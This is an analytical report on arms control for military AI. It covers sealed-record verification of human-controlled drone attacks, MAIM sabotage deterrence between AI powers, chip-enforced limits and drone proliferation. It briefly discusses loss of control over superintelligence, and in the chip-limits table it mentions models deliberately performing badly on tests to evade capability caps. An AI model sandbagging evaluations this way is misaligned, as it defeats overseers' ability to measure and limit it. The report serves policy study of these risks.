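The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. There is no comparable physical measurement for autonomy. Researchers are trying to find out what AI systems do by studying their internal workings, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

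### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way around this problem. A state would prove after an attack that a person had controlled it, instead of proving in advance that the weapon cannot attack by itself. Altmann's 2024 article describes the method in more detail.

1. The operator's control station records the video and other data on the screen, the commands and a view of the operator's hands. It also records the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording begins just before the operator selects a target and ends shortly after the order to attack. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
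2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code calculated from all the data in it. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The control station immediately sends its code to a second glass box on the weapon. This shows that the two were in contact and that the human command came before the shot.
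4. An international organization regularly collects the hashes and checks that the boxes work. The state keeps the full records.
5. Months later, when the information is no longer useful to an enemy, the organization asks for the records of certain attacks. It calculates their hashes again. If they match the ones it collected, nobody has altered the records since they were sealed.

A drone that destroys itself in an attack can't bring back its glass box, so it would send the box's data to the control station just before impact. The organization could investigate attacks chosen at random or those that seemed suspicious. A swarm might raise suspicion if it reacted faster than a person could, or if it split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

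Random checks could catch routine cheating. Suppose a country carries out 10,000 drone attacks in a month, and 100 of them have no valid record of a human command. If inspectors check 300 attacks at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only ten attacks lack a valid record, the chance falls to 26%. Gubrud and Altmann claim in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

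### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal too much. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it has no banned weapons.

Iraq had ended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction made other governments more suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted intrusive inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own military weaknesses.

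Coe and Vaynman use a model to show how much monitoring an agreement needs. A state can start a secret weapons program at a cost of *k*. In each period, the program has a chance *λ* of succeeding, and if it doesn't, the state's rival has a chance *τ* of noticing it. Success is worth *G* more to the state than the punishment it would face if its rival caught it first. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, which the state loses once the program succeeds or its rival notices it. If future benefits count almost as much as present ones, the state will comply when

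[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

A rival has to watch more closely when a secret program can succeed faster. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If the program has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs only a 16% chance of noticing it. The required chance rises to 44% if the program has a 10% chance of succeeding, and to 76% if it has a 15% chance.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was cheating, some level of monitoring would always be enough to sustain an agreement. When inspections reveal more than that, the rival may learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two states can then make a deal only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating without making an attack too attractive.

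Circumstances can change what governments are willing to reveal. Coe and Vaynman show that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on inspections for the INF Treaty only after they came to see inspections as less dangerous than in earlier talks. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, about a 2026 book by Vaynman, describes how domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control between rivals possible.

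### How convincing is Altmann's answer?

Sealed records could greatly reduce the risk that inspections would help an enemy. The international organization would at first receive only codes, which would be useless to a spy, and would see the full records months later. Drone software in Ukraine changes so quickly that much of the information would be out of date by then, although a record might still show how well a camera could recognize a tank at night.

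Inspecting the glass boxes would reveal more. Inspectors would have to visit control stations and bases, and Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. An army that uses thousands of small drones a day might find this impractical even if it wanted to comply. A list of its control stations would also be valuable to an enemy.

Jamming is also a problem for this method. A single-use drone has to send its final data over the radio link, but armies want automation partly because that link often fails just before impact. Even an army that followed the rules would therefore have many incomplete records, so one that broke them could blame jamming for the attacks it didn't want to explain. The treaty could ban drones from attacking without a working link, but that would make jamming even more effective.

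A matching hash also doesn't prove that a record was true when the glass box sealed it. Software could select a target while the control station recorded a computer-generated video of an operator's hands. To make this harder, Gubrud and Altmann propose that the weapon work only with physical keys carried by operators and commanders, and that inspectors check the equipment. But even a genuine recording can't show whether the operator thought about the target or just approved the software's suggestion. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating and test the whole method.

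The most serious weakness for a military balance is the delay between a violation and proof of it. A state could follow the rules for years, keep an autonomous mode ready and switch it on for a surprise attack. Its records might prove the violation a year later, but by then it could have won the war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring works because each period is short and a rival can respond before a secret program gets very far. A rival would not have time to respond if switching on the autonomous mode were the last step and took only minutes.

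Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that a powerful autonomous force would first need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. This is less reassuring now, because a state can test much of the software in simulations, or on legal drones that a person continues to control. Israel's Harpy could already search an area for targets when Altmann wrote in 2024 that such weapons did not yet exist, except perhaps for early models. He added that the chance for a preventive ban might disappear within a few years, and Russia has probably fielded another such weapon, the V2U, since then.

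In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann made a narrower claim than the title of Altmann's later article. They considered their measures sufficient for weapons designed to attack people and less important military targets, but wrote that states might need stronger measures for weapons that could affect the strategic balance. This seems right, because sealed records could help show that an army was following a humanitarian rule during a long war, but they couldn't assure a government that its rival had no swarm ready for a first strike.

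Some limits don't need much checking. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, analyzed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann say states regularly avoid expanding bullets and blinding lasers even without inspections. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining it. Lack of oversight matters most when a state believes cheating could bring a large military advantage.

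A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people might therefore be easier to maintain than one that also covered attacks on ships, radars and missile launchers. A state that secretly broke the narrower ban would gain less, and wreckage and witnesses could help expose repeated violations. But the narrower ban would still allow most of the weapons that could upset a military balance.

Altmann also suggests states could use sealed records before they agree on any treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes, and if a government chose to release a recording, the intermediary would confirm that it was genuine. If a drone fired by mistake during a crisis, its owner could release the record of that one attack without revealing the drone's software. The other government would still have to trust the equipment that made the recording, but it would know nobody had altered the record after the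 attack.

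## Could states deter one another from seeking a decisive lead in AI?

Treaties and sealed records cover weapons that armies already have. Some analysts expect the military balance to depend more on which country develops the most advanced AI, because it could design new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states prevent such a lead by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

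### How a small lead could become decisive

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes two ways AI could upset the military balance. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a program so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks that its owner could disable an enemy's defenses in a single cyberattack. The other is a broader shift in power as armies adopt AI for many tasks at once.

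Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing better AI. Suppose one system can do research 100 times as fast as a leading scientist. An owner with 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million scientists. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that began six months before its rival would have made five years of progress, at the old pace, by the time the rival started.

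Many analysts doubt that a lead would grow like this. According to an article in Lawfare, new weapons spread quickly even before the digital era, and software is easier to copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others.

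*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a gap of a few months is little comfort if research is about to speed up. Much of this dispute is about whether AI research can accelerate so sharply while it still depends on chip factories and long experiments. Nobody knows, but governments may act on their beliefs anyway. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' views about the advantage of being first influenced how far they would risk crisis stability in exercises run by RAND.

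### The threat to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that states have a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control what it builds. If the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may kill everyone, including the rival.

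They fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. If three countries each took a 10% risk independently, there would be a 27% chance that at least one lost control. By comparison, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

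The argument also assumes that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest ones need enormous data centers, which are visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy.

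They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, so that a state can begin with the mildest.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or disabling a data center's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants |
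| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centers or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they propose several measures to keep sabotage from leading to war. States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, develop better cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and build large data centers far from cities. They should also agree not to fortify data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. Controls on AI chips would keep terrorists and small hostile states, which threats might not deter, from starting their own projects.

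The threat of sabotage would also give each state leverage to demand inspections of the other's data centers. Inspectors could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. Eventually, an AI inspector might examine secret code and report only whether the project complied with an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and hope it will push states toward this kind of verification.

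Under this plan, hiding an attack conflicts with using it as a warning. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it provides cover for sabotage. But a developer that blames a software bug won't know that a rival is warning it to stop. Only more open attacks give a clear warning, and they are also more likely to start a conflict.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

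The name MAIM echoes MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to destroy | The attacker's cities and armed forces | At first, only the rival's AI project |
| When it has to act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether it can see the line being crossed | Usually, because sensors detect missile launches, though they can give false alarms | Often not, because no single event marks a bid for dominance |
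| How long the damage lasts | Generations | Perhaps weeks or years, because the owner can rebuild |

The most important difference is probably timing. If nuclear deterrence works, nobody has to act. Under MAIM, a state whose rival keeps pursuing a decisive lead must either attack first or abandon its threat. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike.

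Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM involves preemption instead of retaliation, so they consider it unhelpful to criticize MAIM for lacking features of nuclear deterrence, such as a secure second-strike force. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's concern that a state might not know who had attacked it, because sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never identifies the saboteur. But if MAIM differs this much from nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

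Attacks on nuclear programs are a closer precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq began a larger secret program. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to respond with. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States decided not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

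### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the Chinese company had built it with much less infrastructure than leading American models required.

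Even good intelligence could produce many false warnings. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. If an intelligence agency has a 90% chance of spotting that project and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, it should expect 0.9 correct warnings and 0.95 false ones. An attack based on a single warning would hit the wrong target more than half the time.

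Arnold adds that spying can itself increase tension, because a spy who can see a rival's progress can probably also steal its work. The rival may respond by becoming more secretive or spreading false information about its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the inspections they propose would improve it. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but it makes mistakes more dangerous because a government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects is under pressure to act on unclear evidence.

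The inspections may also be hard to obtain. David Abecassis makes this case in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He finds the argument circular because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but their threat isn't believable unless they can already see when to carry it out. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until its rival admitted inspectors, but Abecassis expects governments to resist such blackmail.

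### Where is the red line?

A threat needs a red line, a point past which the other side should expect a response. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach this line in steps too small to seem worth a confrontation. Abecassis adds that the line is hard to separate from ordinary progress, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research.

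A simple calculation suggests that drawing the line at full automation may be too late. If AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, progress becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of research that AI does | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

AI research would reach the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still did a tenth of the work, so a developer could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. The real speedup would be smaller because AI research also takes time and computing power, but it would still grow without an obvious point at which to intervene.

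Abecassis also fears that research, once fully automated, could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has yet used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

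This is a good answer to the claim that a vague line can never deter. However, unlike a power grid failure, which everyone would notice, an AI taking over the research might be known only to its developer. The answer about speed is weaker because it rests on forecasts that could be wrong.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to observe than a change in how a laboratory does research. But a line that early would prevent much of advanced AI from being developed, including its peaceful uses, and the leading country would have the most to give up.

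### What if sabotage only buys time?

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one made before an attack. They can also replace hardware. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A one-year AI project that lost 11% of its chips at the start would take about 13.5 months, and one that lost half would take two years. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

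Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a related problem. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Their point depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20. The table shows how much punishment, beyond losing the project, would be needed to deter the attempt. It assumes that a state whose project succeeds is too powerful to punish.

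| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra punishment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 80% | 3.75 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 95% | None |

Very reliable sabotage can deter by itself. Sabotage that works half the time deters only if the state also threatens a punishment almost as large as the prize. A leader who expects the loser of the race to be conquered would value success at far more than 20 and be even harder to deter. For this reason, Abecassis expects MAIM to turn into threats against targets unrelated to AI, which are more likely to start a war.

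Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose slower and safer methods. If it fortified its data centers and refused to negotiate, others would at least learn its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

Delay would be valuable if governments used the time to reach an agreement. But if both sides sabotage each other equally, the one that was ahead stays ahead. Even if the reply is correct, much of the objection still holds, because a state that had already tried covert sabotage and open cyberattacks would have few options left except missile strikes.

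### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a nuclear power could deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

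Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. As Mazarr recounts, they warned that constant scrutiny and ambiguous evidence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected an attack on its project might attack its rival's first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect governments to accept this once they understand what superintelligence could do, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. They add that the danger of war would exist even without MAIM, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals by other means.

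But such a norm protects the saboteur only if the victim accepts it, and a government whose companies were training what they called an ordinary commercial model probably wouldn't. Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example also counts against them, because if vague nuclear threats have helped protect American power plants from cyberattack, they could also protect the plants that supply American data centers.

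Despite their reply, this objection still mostly holds for open attacks. Threats of spying and quiet sabotage are easier to believe, since nuclear powers already break into one another's networks without going to war. MAIM may therefore accurately describe how rivals will slow one another down, but it is much less convincing as a way to stop a country determined to continue.

### Riding out the transition

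Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), suggests that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whoever develops it first. AGI here means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. The paper does not offer a plan to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would make an attack on American AI less effective and a rival's lead less frightening.

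In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller had earlier described three ways a state can prevent attacks on its AI projects. It can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals so that they see less reason to attack. Secret sabotage is difficult to retaliate against, which is one reason to prefer protection.

Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is more detailed. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, fortify others and keep spare capacity. It would also protect power and water systems and prepare the public to cope with disruption. Dispersal can make an attack much less likely to succeed. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each site and must disable all of them, its chance of success falls from 80% against one site to 33% against five and 11% against ten. These figures hold only if each site can carry on alone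 and no single software flaw would disable them all.

Resilience might also help a country compete, because a country that recovers quickly from failures can use AI more widely. Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive edge over time.

Supporters of MAIM and supporters of resilience disagree about whether to harden data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic, because a rival would lose its chance to stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr sees protection as stabilizing, because nobody gains from attacking a target that will survive.

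Experience with nuclear weapons supports both views, since protected missiles discourage a first strike but missile defenses can encourage one. Protecting hospitals, the power grid and the nuclear command system threatens nobody, but a bunker for an AI project that might disarm a country's rivals would look more like a missile defense.

The lagging country could also make itself more resilient, so that it had less reason to fear a rival's success. This seems the most promising part of the strategy, but it works only if defenses can keep up with new weapons. If recursive AI development gave one country decades of progress in a few years, its rival might survive the first new weapon but have no defense against the next.

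### Chips that could enforce a promise

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider whether AI chips could enforce limits themselves. They propose giving each chip a second processor that would check whether the chip was following a set of rules. Both would sit in a sealed case that disabled the chip if anyone opened it. The second processor would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them with secret digital keys.

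A state could still leave such an agreement, but it would first have to manufacture enough unrestricted chips. That would give its rivals time to react, whereas they would have almost none if the state switched on a hidden autonomous mode in its drones.

Aarne and Petrie describe several promises that chips might support.

| Promise | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training | Cap the computing power or data used for a model | Better algorithms would get more from the same resources |
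| Limit abilities | Stop models that score too high on tests | Developers could make a model perform badly on purpose |
| Share models | Give rivals access to the leading models | The leader would have to give up much of its advantage |
| Give rivals a veto | Let each bloc stop the other's chips by refusing to renew a license | A rival could disrupt an economy that depended on those chips |
| Protect nuclear deterrence | Ban work on technology that could disarm other states | Inspectors would have to watch almost all research |

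A limit on chips alone would not keep two countries equal for long. Suppose both have the same number of chips, but one triples the efficiency of its algorithms each year while the other doubles it. After three years, the first would get 27 times as much from each chip as at the start and the second 8 times as much, giving the first a lead of more than three to one.

Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a less explosive version of MAIM. They don't expect states to use it often, but it would give the lagging country a way to demand a slowdown or access to technology. Disabling chips by agreement would also be less likely to start a war than bombing them. The leading country would probably prefer a narrower promise to leave nuclear forces alone, because it could then keep most of its lead. The lagging country would do better to demand broader limits early, while it still had bargaining power.

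Each side would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would run only if both agreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 finished chips. They would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000.

The whole system was still a proposal in 2025. States would also have to find and monitor large stocks of AI chips made without the extra processor. The system would therefore help little in a crisis that came before states had replaced or registered those chips.

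### Restraint that a rival can see

A state could try to calm its rivals without waiting for new chips or a treaty. Mazarr proposes that the United States formally promise not to attack China's AI projects, in the hope that China would make the same promise. The United States would also use new AI abilities with restraint, so that other countries had less reason to think it planned to dominate them.

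Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such assurances would persuade anyone. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Fearon identified the same problem with promises by rising powers, and Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough.

Restraint is more convincing when it requires a state to give up an advantage that an aggressor would want to keep. For example, a country could let foreign observers count the chips at its largest data centers, sell rivals access to its best models, or delay a large military expansion that satellites would be able to see, such as a mass build-up of drones. But the safest steps for a state to take alone are also the easiest to reverse, so they may do more to slow a crisis than to settle it.

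### Would faster progress be safer?

In the same collection as Mueller's chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that faster progress toward AGI could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that faster progress would shorten this period. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

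Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could simulate how a rival might respond to a blockade, for example, or trace the economic effects of sanctions. If rivals used similar simulations, their forecasts might differ less and they might misread each other less often. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, rather than rely on a single AI under United Nations control.

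Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. Governments would need to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the underlying code. She admits that a state could lose an advantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. Competition may therefore produce the necessary speed but discourage openness.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that speed itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. AI companies once held some finished models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

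A shorter dangerous period is safer only if the danger in each year doesn't rise too much. If the chance of war is 2% each year, the total risk over ten years is about 18%. A three-year transition has a lower total risk only if the annual risk stays below about 6.5%. A faster transition could easily push the annual risk above that level, since sudden shifts in power tempt a declining state to attack. Kreps's case for visible progress is therefore stronger than her case for rapid progress.

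Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about how long the uncertain period would last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, acceleration could shorten the period only a little.

### What governments have done

Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted MAIM. When Mazarr wrote, American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. A government that holds either view has little reason to sabotage its rival's data centers now.

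The two countries have instead set out competing plans. In late July 2025, the United States published *Winning the Race*, and China published a plan proposing a new international organization for AI cooperation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that favors a strong nuclear deterrent, is skeptical of such cooperation. It argues that China is behind in advanced models and chips and would benefit from slowing everyone else down, and that states cannot count and cap AI as they did missiles.

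American export controls are the closest example of a state trying to hold back a rival's AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. These controls deny China new equipment but, unlike sabotage, do not damage what it already has.

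The United States has also begun a large program. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories and supercomputers to speed up scientific research with AI. In his order, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose was scientific discovery rather than superintelligence. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge whether that was its only purpose.

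A later American order, Executive Order 14409, provides for classified tests of AI models and the selection of "trusted partners". In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed ways to strengthen both processes, partly because the order had no established criteria for choosing partners. Classified tests may help American officials understand what the models can do, but they don't give China the visible evidence of progress that Kreps considers necessary for stability.

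## Does a balance between states protect people from small groups or from their own rulers?

A government that can deter every rival army may be unable to deter a small group it cannot find. A balance with foreign powers also does little to stop a ruler from using the country's forces against its own people. Automated weapons could make both dangers worse, because they allow fewer people to carry out an attack.

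### Whom can a threat deter?

The threat of retaliation deters attackers who have something to lose and expect to be identified. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 50% chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 5, and the attack is worthwhile. A group without cities or factories might lose only 15 to retaliation, so even a 50% chance of being identified wouldn't deter it. The threat also has little effect on attackers who plan to die.

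Drones make it easier for attackers to hide who they are. In October 2023, drones attacked a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people. No group claimed responsibility. In September 2019, a drone and missile attack briefly cut Saudi Arabia's oil production by about half. The Houthis, a movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement, and neither country bombed Iran in response.

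Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, writes that attackers could use drones to make an attack look like someone else's. A group that wanted two states to fight could launch one state's model of drone at the other. A balance of power does not protect against this and may even help the group, because a state that always retaliates quickly is easier to trick into war.

Deterrence still works to some extent against small groups. Even suicidal attackers usually want to succeed, so good defenses can discourage them. States can also threaten the governments that shelter or supply a group, as the United States did before it overthrew the Taliban in 2001. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, since they depend on it for recruits and resources. None of this would restrain a small cult that had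 no sponsor and wanted to kill as many people as possible.

The Houthis fall between a state and a hidden group, since they hold territory that an enemy can bomb. Between November 2023 and January 2025, they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles and drones. After about seven weeks of American bombing in the spring of 2025, they agreed to stop attacking American ships, but they sank two other ships that July. Retaliation limited which ships they attacked but did not end the attacks.

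### How automated weapons spread

Unlike nuclear weapons, drones don't require rare materials that other governments could monitor. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, notes that sanctions have not stopped Russia from getting the chips it needs, because ordinary consumer products contain them. An add-on that lets a small drone finish its attack after losing contact with the pilot costs about $500.

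Software spreads even more easily. Kallenborn (2020) reports in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones against 50 others using ArduPilot, an autopilot program that anyone can download for free. Kallenborn found no commercial software that let drones coordinate as a true swarm, but programs for flying many at once were increasingly available.

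Governments also pass designs to one another, sometimes unintentionally. Russia builds Iran's Shahed drone. The United States captured a Shahed, copied it and sent its version, LUCAS, to its forces in the Middle East. Kempkey and colleagues report concerns that Iran could likewise copy captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis or to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement.

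This spread helps small states as well as armed groups. By about 2020, 95 countries had military drones, according to a count Kallenborn cites in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A small country that cannot afford a modern air force can now threaten an invader's tanks and supply trucks. But it can also threaten its neighbors' cities, and Choussat expects advanced swarms to be most useful to hostile states that lack nuclear weapons.

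Fighters in small wars gain experience that they can't download, such as how to get past jamming and fit drones into an attack. In July 2025, the press reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Most foreign fighters don't bring such skills home to use in terrorism. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot at home. But plots that included these veterans were more likely to kill people.

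### What armed groups have done so far

The available figures come from different countries and count different things, so they don't add up to a global trend.

| Period | Group | Reported use of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of Mosul, 2016–17 | Islamic State | More than 100 attacks in one month |
| January 2018 | Syrian rebels | 13 homemade drones sent against two Russian bases |
| 2020 to mid-2023 | Mexican cartels | 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 |
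| Late 2024 | Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), Syria | About 150 FPV drones and 20 operators from Ukraine, in addition to its own drones |
| August 2025 | An armed group in Colombia | An attack on a police helicopter that officials blamed on a drone, with at least 12 officers killed |

The Mexican figures show the clearest growth, but they end in mid-2023, so they don't show how common such attacks are now. The increase came before the reports about cartel members in Ukraine, so training there did not cause it. In Syria, HTS overthrew the government in December 2024, but it had been making drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help reportedly played only a modest role.

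Neither side's account of the 2018 drone attack in Syria should be taken at face value. The drones were made of plywood and tape and carried small bombs. Russia said it had stopped all of them without injuries. The group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed a $400 million air-defense launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent evidence of this.

All of these groups relied mainly on human pilots or simple preset flights. In *Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter, Kallenborn dates the first use of a swarm in combat to Israel's operations in May 2021. By 2025, some Ukrainian units let groups of drones coordinate an attack after a person chose the target. When Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026, members of armed groups were learning skills from these wars, but the groups had not yet visibly acquired the AI.

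### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms, which control their own movement and choose their own targets, belong in the same category as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn compares them with existing weapons of mass destruction on three points.

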